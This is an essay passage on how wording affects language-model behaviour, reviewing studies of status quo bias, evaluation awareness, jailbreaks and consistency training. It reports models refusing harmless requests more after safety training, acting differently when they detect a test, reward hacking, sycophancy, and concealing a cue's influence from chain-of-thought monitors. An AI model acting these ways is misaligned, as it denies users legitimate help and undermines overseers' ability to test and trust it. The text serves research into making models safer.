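Anthropocene's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (October 2026) reported that chatbots were 7.5 times more likely to recommend keeping the status quo than doing something new. The figure comes from *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026), by Wynes, Shah and Milardović.

ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a study that tested six chatbots on 24 scenarios, each setting emissions cuts against animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom or equality. The researchers varied the size of the trade-off in each scenario from 1% to 100% in steps of one percentage point. They presented the plan at each size once as a new proposal and once as already in place, which made 4,800 prompts per chatbot. In one pair, a political staffer asks about pausing wind turbines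 while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against introducing the pause, but also against repealing it if it already exists.

On average, the chatbots supported a plan about 70% of the time if it existed and 34% if it was new. An existing plan was therefore about twice as likely to get support, not 7.5 times. As ScholarPeer points out, 7.5 is a ratio of *odds*, the chance of support divided by the chance of no support. The rounded averages give an odds ratio of only about 4.5:

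(0.70 / 0.30) / (0.34 / 0.66) ≈ 4.5

The published figure may come from a statistical model that accounts for differences between scenarios, which can produce a larger ratio than the averages do.

This framing changes the meaning, in the sense used for Priya's problem. "75% lean" and "25% fat" describe the same beef, but whether a policy already exists is a fact that can justify a different answer. Repeal has its own drawbacks, people may have made plans around the policy, and its existence suggests that somebody once thought it worthwhile.

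Such reasons can justify some difference, but perhaps not one this large. If a chatbot supports a plan whenever its cost stays below some limit on the 100-point scale, the averages would mean that it accepts costs of up to 34% for a new plan and up to 70% for an existing one. When the cost is 1% of the savings, as with the turbines, the advice should depend mainly on how much the pause helps the birds.

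The chatbots may also tend to answer "no" regardless of the question. In the wordings that Anthropocene quotes, one version asks whether to implement a policy and the other whether to repeal it, so answering no favours the status quo in both. Asking whether to *keep* the policy would distinguish this tendency from a preference for the status quo, which would then produce a yes. The same ambiguity affects *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), in which Grok and Mistral rejected progressive and conservative proposals from Swiss referendums at similar rates. The paper attributes this to aversion to change, but a habit of saying no would produce the same result. Other models voted no about half the time.

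People favour existing arrangements as well. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large, nationally representative sample rated a town layout designed for walking and cycling lower when it was described as planned than when it was described as already in place. This difference in wording affected ratings more than whether participants cycled or regularly drove. Wynes and colleagues don't want developers to remove the bias from models entirely, since caution about change is sometimes useful. They recommend that people who ask models for climate advice know about the bias and write their prompts with it in mind.

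### When the response should change

"How do I reset the passcode on my phone?" and "How do I reset the passcode on her phone?" differ by one word. A model should help with the first request, but may need to ask whether the user has permission before helping with the second. Training a model to ignore small differences in wording would be a mistake if the model also learned to ignore this one.

In a safety decision, wording is often the only evidence of what the person intends and where the request comes from. A model has to respond to differences in wording that carry such evidence and ignore the rest. This problem rarely arises in arithmetic, because the way someone asks for Priya's total doesn't change the total.

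An added sentence can be hard to classify as a change in wording or in meaning. In one of the Reddit posts, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. His behaviour was the same in both versions, but a man who asks whether he was wrong seems more open to criticism than one who denies it, and some readers would hold the denial against him.

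Paraphrasing a sentence added to a prompt can help show whether a model responds to the sentence's meaning or just its wording. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more requests about criminal cases when the prompt stated that the user was a lawyer or worked for a supreme court. The researchers then paraphrased these statements and retested them on 200 requests about sexual offences or similar material. Refusals remained far more common than without any such statement. Llama's refusal counts with the original and paraphrased statements differed by only one.

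The paper concludes that the effect comes from the claim of authority, not from how the claim is worded. That fits the results for Llama but only partly fits those for Apertus, another of the models. With the statement about a lawyer, Apertus refused 34 requests in the original wording and 57 in the paraphrase, so the claim and its wording both mattered. Refusing is also an odd response to the claim, since a lawyer on a criminal case usually has a better reason than most people to ask about a crime.

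A model can also ignore a change that matters. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes slight edits to moral scenarios that greatly change their meaning, a moral counterpart to the directional tests by Ribeiro and colleagues. It predicts that the models' ratings will change less than people's, because most of the words stay the same.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, combine invariance tests and directional tests into one rule, that if two inputs are related in a certain way, their outputs should be related in a matching way. For example, two wordings of the same harmless request should both get help, while the two passcode requests should get different treatment. Finding either failure requires comparing replies to related requests, because a single reply may look sensible on its own.

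### Do models recognise a test by its wording?

Safety tests often look artificial, with labelled scenarios, numbered options and unusually complete descriptions. If a model can distinguish a test from a real request, it may behave differently in the test. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open models with up to 32 billion weights. Each model read conversations and judged whether they came from tests or from real use. The score was the AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5. Twenty-four models did better than chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714. People scored 0.819 in an earlier study.

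Much of this ability seems to come from recognising format. When the researchers used tests and real requests that were each written in both benchmark format and casual language, the best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to guessing. It labelled nearly everything in benchmark format as a test, including the real requests.

The models' internal states may contain more information than their answers do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple probes on the states of six models, and all six probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. Nayan and colleagues found that a probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on reworded questions that made the models' answers much worse. They also cite evidence that probes of this kind often detect format unless the training prompts separate format from context. Probe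 results like these don't show that the models act on the distinction.

Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Adding a statement that a grader would assess the response lowered the rate to 13.2%, while a statement that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. Because both statements made the models more cautious by similar amounts, this result doesn't support the paper's warning that models may look safer in tests than they are in use. The size of the drops again depended on the grader. Both were below one percentage point when a program looked for keywords instead of a language model judging the responses.

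In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) tried to make test prompts look real without changing their meaning. For each of 371 role-play scenarios, they generated seven rewrites and kept the one that a probe rated most like real use. Across six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, deceptive replies fell by an average of 25 percentage points, while honest replies and refusals each rose by about 13.

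The paper attributes the change to evaluation awareness, but in its printed example the cause may simply be that the rewrite changed the meaning. In the original, the model plays an employee who wants to spread rumours about a rival, and a colleague asks about her missed deadlines. In the rewrite, a user who wants the same promotion as the rival asks what to say to damage her reputation. Only the rewrite asks for help with hurting an actual person, so it is sensible for a model to play along with the original and refuse the rewrite.

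Only 26.4% of the rewritten prompts scored above the probe's threshold for real use, up from 14.8% before rewriting. Xiong and colleagues manually checked all 371 rewrites for intent, but a stricter check would test whether each original and its rewrite require the same response. They also compared their rewrites with randomly altered prompts, but reported only the probe's scores for that comparison. Testing the models on equally large changes that leave a prompt just as test-like would show how much of the effect comes from recognising the test.

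### What one wording can show

One unsafe reply is enough to show that a model can fail, but a safe reply shows only that the model handled that wording under those settings, as judged by that grader. A benchmark that uses one wording per request can still be useful for comparing two versions of a model, provided that the requests and the grader stay the same and the developer hasn't trained on those wordings.

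Testing a request in more wordings reveals more failures. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, which used five wordings, one wording revealed on average 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five, two revealed 73%, and three revealed 85%. Three wordings are not enough in general, because these percentages are based only on failures found with those five. A sixth wording could reveal new failures and lower every figure.

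A model that passes a large safety test may still fail on some wordings. Suppose testers draw 300 wordings of a request at random from those users might write, and the model handles all of them safely. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass this test about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the test can rule out rates much above 1% but not smaller ones. At a rate of 0.1%, a million such requests would still produce about 1,000 unsafe answers. The calculation doesn't cover people who choose their wording to get an unsafe answer, because their wordings aren't a random sample.

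A safety test that rewords harmful requests should also reword harmless ones in the same ways, ideally on the same subjects. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

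## Does consistency training make safety behaviour steadier, and what can go wrong?

A model that refuses a harmful request in one wording but answers it in another shows the behaviour its developer wants, but not reliably. Consistency training is meant to extend that behaviour to the prompts where it fails. Most safety versions use pairs of prompts. A *clean prompt* is a request on its own, and a *cued prompt* is the same request with an added cue that should not change the response. The model's own reply to the clean prompt is the training target for the cued one, so nobody has to write an ideal answer. As with consistency rewards for reasoning, this can also teach a model to repeat its mistakes.

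### Sycophancy as a failure to ignore a cue

*Sycophancy* is a tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a model answers £31 to Priya's problem, but £29 when the user adds "I think it's £29". Pres and colleagues treat this as a failure of invariance. Their rule gives a pair of answers −1 if the answers differ in meaning but the prompts differ only in the preference the user reveals, and 0 otherwise. The switch to £29 therefore scores −1, and calculating that score doesn't require the correct answer.

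Calling the user's opinion a cue assumes that it carries no information about the answer. That assumption is reasonable for a sum the model can compute by itself, but less so when the user has information the model lacks.

### Copying the clean answer

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the method now known as BCT:

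1. The model answers the clean prompt.
2. A program pairs that answer with the cued prompt.
3. Fine-tuning makes the answer more probable after the cued prompt.

The loss for each pair is

loss = −log P(clean answer | cued prompt)

The loss is 1.61 if the model has a 20% chance of giving its clean answer to the cued prompt, and 0.11 if the chance is 90%.

Chua and colleagues tested nine kinds of biased reasoning and found that training against one also reduced the other eight. The method might therefore help with biases that nobody has identified yet. But it needs a version of the prompt without the bias, which sometimes doesn't exist. For example, a model may favour an answer option because of its place in the list, and the options always have to be listed in some order.

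### Copying the internal state

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared BCT with a new method that works on the model's internal states instead of its words. The researchers first tested the idea with activation patching. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, multiple-choice questions with a wrong suggestion from the user, and replaced its internal states at every layer and prompt token with those from the same question without the suggestion. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without patching. Patching a single middle layer raised the figure only to 65%.

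The 86% is probably close to the highest possible score. This model gets 39% of the clean questions wrong. If the suggestion is chosen at random from the three wrong options, it will match the model's own mistake on a third of those questions, or 13% of all questions.

Patching needs a clean copy of every prompt, which real users don't supply. *Activation consistency training*, or ACT, trains the model to produce the clean states without one:

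loss = average of ‖*h*(cued) − *h*₀(clean)‖²

Here *h* is the internal state of the model being trained, and the target *h*₀ is the internal state of the original model, which stays frozen. If *h*₀ could change, training could also reduce the difference between the two by making the model treat clean prompts as if they had cues.

The average covers every layer, but only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. If the cued prompt begins "I think it's £29" and continues with Priya's problem, the whole problem is shared. When Irpan and colleagues tried to match the states at every position, training became unstable. Using only the shared ending loses little when the cue comes first, because a cue can only affect the tokens that follow it. When the cue comes last, the shared ending may be only the marker that closes the prompt, which leaves little to train on.

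### Results on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini's thinking mode turned off. They compared BCT and ACT with fine-tuning on older answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and with preference training, which pushes the model towards its clean reply and away from its current reply to the cued prompt. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, with its accuracy on unmodified MMLU questions in brackets.

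| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | Older answers | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% (61.0%) | 61.7% (61.6%) | 64.0% (58.6%) | 61.8% (52.8%) | 72.0% (60.9%) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% (76.9%) | 80.0% (78.7%) | 82.4% (77.7%) | 70.3% (77.3%) | 71.9% (77.2%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% (65.9%) | 74.0% (66.0%) | 73.3% (66.5%) | 64.0% (65.3%) | 66.1% (65.3%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% (81.4%) | 79.5% (82.3%) | 80.1% (83.3%) | 73.0% (79.7%) | 72.5% (82.9%) |
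| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% (90.3%) | 89.2% (89.1%) | 86.7% (87.8%) | 81.4% (66.4%) | 73.0% (89.6%) |

BCT and ACT each improved the Gemma models by about 10 to 15 points. On Gemini, BCT gained 3.2 points, while ACT's gain of 0.7 was within the margin of error. Gemini still had room to improve, since a model with its accuracy would match the user's wrong suggestion by chance on only about 3% of questions. ACT also achieved less than half of what patching had on Gemma 2 2B.

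The older answers hurt the strongest model most, lowering Gemini's accuracy on ordinary questions by 24 points. Irpan and colleagues call this problem *capability staleness*, in which the model learns to imitate a weaker one. They also describe *specification staleness*, in which stored answers follow rules the developer has since changed. BCT avoids both problems by generating new target answers with the current model.

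### Harmful requests and needless refusals

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Irpan and colleagues trained each model on 830 to 1,330 examples in which it had refused the clean request but answered the cued version. The older answers this time came from the previous generation of the same model family. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show a large benefit and a real drawback.

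| Training | Harmful requests answered, ClearHarm | Harmful requests answered, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Older answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Preference training | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |

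BCT nearly eliminated harmful answers on ClearHarm, but the model still failed on 2.9% of the 1,068 prompts (about 31), and a persistent attacker could find such failures. Refusals of harmless requests rose from about 10% to 22% on XSTest and from 2% to 27% on WildJailbreak. Both sets of harmless requests are small (86 and 105). The requests were also written to look suspicious, so the rise for ordinary users would be smaller.

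The training data probably explains much of this over-refusal. Every target was a refusal, so the model could reduce its loss by learning to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak. That would also explain why refusals rose most on WildJailbreak, whose harmless requests imitate the style of harmful ones. The usual remedy is to add harmless requests that look suspicious, paired with helpful answers. Irpan and colleagues expect this to reduce the problem, but they left it out so that they could compare the methods in isolation.

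The benefit of fresh data was also less clear here. On Gemini, training on older answers prevented fewer harmful replies than BCT but caused fewer needless refusals. MMLU accuracy was 0.5 to 1.6 points lower with older answers than with BCT, a much smaller difference than in the sycophancy test. A model only one generation older may not be weak enough for training on its answers to do much harm.

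### Other layers and other threats

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two more internal targets. AttCT matches the attention weights for the two prompts, and MLPCT matches the states inside the network's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Averaged over five models, both did better than BCT on sycophancy cues left out of training, with AttCT reducing biased answers to about 2% of their original level and MLPCT to 19%.

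Which method worked best depended on the threat. Some attacks supply the opening words of the model's own reply. Gautam and colleagues explain that these words come after the whole prompt, so the prompt's internal states are the same with or without them. Methods that match those states therefore have nothing to correct. BCT trains on the reply itself and removed the attack's effect completely.

Another test gave the model harmless biographical facts that together led it to adopt the identity of a historical or fictional figure. BCT and MLPCT both stopped this for 43 figures that were not in the training data. But MLPCT also made the model worse at discussing harmless people, so the model had learned to disregard biographical information that it sometimes needed.

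Training against one problem can also affect others. The table shows results for Gemma 3 27B. A judge model scored frustration from 0 to 10, based on how distressed Gemma's replies sounded after a user repeatedly rejected Gemma's work.

| Trained against | Sycophancy (untrained = 1) | Harmful requests answered | Frustration | Extra harmful replies when the attacker supplies the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
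| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Sycophancy (MLPCT) | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| Jailbreaks (BCT) | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Frustration (BCT) | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

Training against frustration raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. Jailbreak training cut sycophancy by more than half but did not reduce jailbreaks in this table. Irpan and colleagues had lowered the jailbreak rate on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0% for the same model, so the result evidently depends on the training data and settings as well as the method.

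BCT can also repair a weakness in another kind of safety training. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as reckless financial advice, can make it misbehave much more widely, which is called *emergent misalignment*. *Inoculation prompting* counters this by adding an instruction to the training examples that openly describes the bad behaviour. The model then links the behaviour to the instruction and mostly behaves well without it. But adding the instruction, or something like it, to a later prompt can bring the bad behaviour back.

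Gautam and colleagues trained models to give the same good answers with the instruction as they gave without it. Bad behaviour under the instruction fell to near zero in three models, and it also fell sharply under paraphrases of the instruction. But the training rewards ignoring a system prompt, so developers should check that the model still follows legitimate ones. Scores on two general benchmarks hardly changed, but that isn't enough to show that it does.

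### Matching rates instead of words

BCT trains the model to reproduce a reply written without the cue, so it also discourages any mention of the cue. If the cue still affects the answer, people who monitor the model's chain of thought would lose their evidence of that influence. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B to resist an argument for a wrong answer, then tested them on hard multiple-choice questions with that cue and five others. After BCT, both models mentioned the cues much less often, even when the cue had apparently changed their answer.

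Their alternative, RMCT, uses reinforcement learning to match only how often the model does something, such as choosing the option the user suggested. The model answers each prompt 128 times. Let *p* be the share of answers to the cued prompt that follow the suggestion, and *p*₀ the share of answers to the clean prompt that pick the same option. Each answer to the cued prompt earns

reward = −(*p* − *p*₀) × (*t* − *p*)

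where *t* is 1 if that answer follows the suggestion and 0 if it doesn't. With *p* = 40% and *p*₀ = 5%, an answer that follows the suggestion gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets +0.14. Once the rates match, every reward is zero. The reward doesn't depend on how the model explains its choice, so it doesn't directly penalise mentioning the cue.

On the five cues not in the training data, RMCT reduced Llama's cue-following about as much as BCT did. It reduced GPT-OSS's cue-following more than BCT, whose average effect on that model was no different from zero. RMCT didn't significantly reduce mentions of any of these five cues, although GPT-OSS mentioned the training cue less often.

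Some of the "changed" answers must be due to chance, because the test used one answer per prompt and both models got fewer than 15% of the clean questions right before training. A model that picks at random from five options would switch to the suggested one 16% of the time, and it would have no reason to mention the cue. If BCT removes real influence, chance switches make up more of the remaining changes, and mentions will fall even if the model mentions every cue that influences it. But this can't explain the result for GPT-OSS, where BCT reduced mentions of the new cues without reducing their average influence.

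RMCT also doesn't need a clean prompt. It can pull the rates for several versions of a prompt towards their average, which would work when the versions differ in the order of answer options, though the average isn't necessarily the right rate. RMCT needed only 64 training questions, while BCT needed about 2,000, but those 64 required 16,384 sampled answers. RMCT may also still indirectly push a model to hide the cue, since training on final answers can change how the model reasons.

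### When the clean answer is already bad

All the methods that copy clean behaviour share one condition, that the behaviour must already be good. If BCT worked perfectly, the cued prompt would get the response that the clean prompt used to get:

rate of bad replies to cued prompts after training = rate of bad replies to clean prompts before training

If a model misbehaves on 5% of clean prompts and 40% of cued ones, consistency training would lower the cued rate to 5%. If the clean rate were 60%, training would make the model worse. The method therefore helps only when the model behaves better on clean prompts, a condition Irpan and colleagues also state. They met it by keeping only jailbreak examples in which the model had refused the clean request. A person or another model has to judge whether it refused, so the method still needs some labels.

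Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the condition fails. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion weights to create 108 deliberately flawed ones, each with one of four faults:

- *Reward hacking*: the model games a test instead of doing the task, for instance by writing code that only passes the known test cases.
- *Emergent misalignment*: narrow training on bad advice leads to harmful replies elsewhere.
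- *Spurious correlations*: the model relies on an irrelevant clue, such as linking the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review to a high rating.
- *Sycophancy*: the model confirms users' wrong answers to problems about greatest common divisors.

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT. The other five had the model generate its own new training answers, for example by revising a draft, keeping the answer it was most confident in, or keeping only answers that agreed across formats.

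| Fault | Runs in which the fault became less common, all seven methods | Average change with ACT | Average change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses faults that vary between prompts and strengthens stable ones. Their sycophantic models replied with a rigid template of praise and agreement, while the reward hacks varied widely. It is uncertain whether BCT increases sycophancy, because sycophancy became less common in 35% of those runs, which is not significantly different from half.

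They attribute the conflict with Irpan and colleagues to the models each study started with. Irpan and colleagues used normal models, whose answers to clean prompts are usually not sycophantic, while these flawed models often showed the fault even on clean prompts. That is a little odd, because the printed example of a clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, with no user opinion to agree with. But the models had trained only on confirmations of correct answers, so they may have learned to praise and confirm even when the user had offered no answer.

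The printed example for emergent misalignment raises another problem. The clean prompt asks what to do with a small emergency fund, and the cued prompt adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns. A financial adviser should take that willingness into account. A model that learns to ignore it may give less reckless advice, but the advice will no longer reflect the user's tolerance for risk.

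Africa and Mani also found that picking the highest-scoring of several answers strengthens a fault if faulty answers tend to score higher. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are sycophantic and those always get higher confidence scores. The highest-scoring of three answers will be sycophantic unless all three are honest, so the rate among the new training answers rises to 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. In practice, the scores were nearly unrelated to the faults, and using one answer with no selection worked about as well against reward hacking.

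A control that trained the model on one of its own answers per prompt also reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs. Some of these faults therefore seem to fade with almost any further training, perhaps because a short fine-tuning run had created them. The control did not increase sycophancy, which suggests that scoring and revising answers contributed to the increase.

After consistency training, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models trained only to predict text, but hardly changed in versions already trained on human feedback. This is reassuring for developers who apply consistency training last. However, average scores on a test of harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Ordinary fine-tuning can also make models refuse less often, so this effect may not be specific to consistency training. Africa and Mani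 recommend fixing stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and repeating the safety tests afterwards.

### Do models also stop using helpful cues?

Users are sometimes right. Suppose a model is right with probability *a* on its own, and it adopts the user's suggestion with probability *f*. If the suggestion is right with probability *r*, whether or not the model would have been, then

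change in accuracy = *f* × (*r* − *a*)

A model that is 70% accurate on its own and follows half of all suggestions loses 25 percentage points of accuracy with users who are right 20% of the time, but gains 10 with users who are right 90% of the time. A model that ignores every suggestion avoids the loss but also misses the gain. A *selective* model would resist wrong suggestions and still accept right ones.

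Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested whether BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT teach models to reject wrong suggestions while still following right ones. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,213 questions, and the user's suggestion was right in 239 of them. On questions the models got wrong without a suggestion, training reduced the influence of right and wrong suggestions by about the same amount. The difference ranged from 2 points in one direction to 7 in the other, and the reduction was usually larger for right suggestions.

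This follows from the objective, because a model can minimise all of these losses by ignoring the cue completely. BCT can even reward the model for rejecting a right answer. In 144 of the 239 cases where the suggestion was right, Gemma's own clean answer disagreed with it, and the clean answer was still the target.

Gupta and colleagues then used the answer key to correct or discard bad targets. The model remained more willing to accept right suggestions, but it also resisted wrong ones less. No version met the standard they had set in advance for a selective model, which was that helpful cue-following should fall by at most half as much as harmful cue-following.

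The test was demanding. Checking a suggested answer is often easier than finding one, but it still takes some working, and the models had to reply with a single letter. A model that can't solve a question also has little basis for telling good suggestions from bad. The results are therefore strong evidence that these methods don't teach selectivity, but weak evidence about whether reasoning models can learn it. Gupta and colleagues point to work by Wang and colleagues, who trained models on cues that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers. Those models resisted bad cues and still performed well when the cue was right.

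The cue's position also mattered. In training, the cue always came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of the harmful cue-following, and BCT made Llama slightly worse. Training BCT with cues in four positions helped when the cue came at the end, but on Llama it halved the benefit when the cue came at the start. Testing with the cue only in its training position will therefore overstate how well the method works.

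A small set of attention heads carries the cue's influence to the answer. Resetting those heads to their clean values corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that remained after training, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. Consistency training seems to have weakened this pathway without removing it. Later fine-tuning on harmless instructions made all the trained models follow cues more often, but it did the same to the original models, so the increase may not be specific to consistency training.

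### Should developers optimise for consistency?

Pres and colleagues argue for consistency training in general. Ordinary training scores one response at a time, so they propose adding a consistency score to the usual objective. The usual objective is still needed because a model trained only for consistency could score well by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They also concede that too much consistency could make a model rigid, and they cite Africa and Mani's finding that it can amplify sycophancy. They argue only for correcting particular inconsistencies, not for perfect consistency.

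Their main practical argument is that developers can specify how two answers should relate more easily than they can write the right answer to every prompt. That works for jailbreaks, where the cued request should get the same refusal as the clean one. It works less well for users' suggestions, where the model should change its answer if the user is right. Applying that rule requires the right answer or good evidence about how reliable the user is. Gupta and colleagues tried and failed to make BCT selective, which suggests that even an answer key may not be enough if the training still consists of copying target answers.

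The proposal is more promising for the problem that Imran and colleagues found, because Pres and colleagues extend consistency to a model's descriptions of its own behaviour. If a model's working presents its answer as the result of arithmetic alone, removing "I think it's £29" from the prompt should leave the answer unchanged. If the answer changes, the explanation was misleading. A reward based on this comparison would penalise explanations that omit the suggestion's influence. A model could earn the reward either by ignoring the suggestion or by disclosing that it had relied on it.
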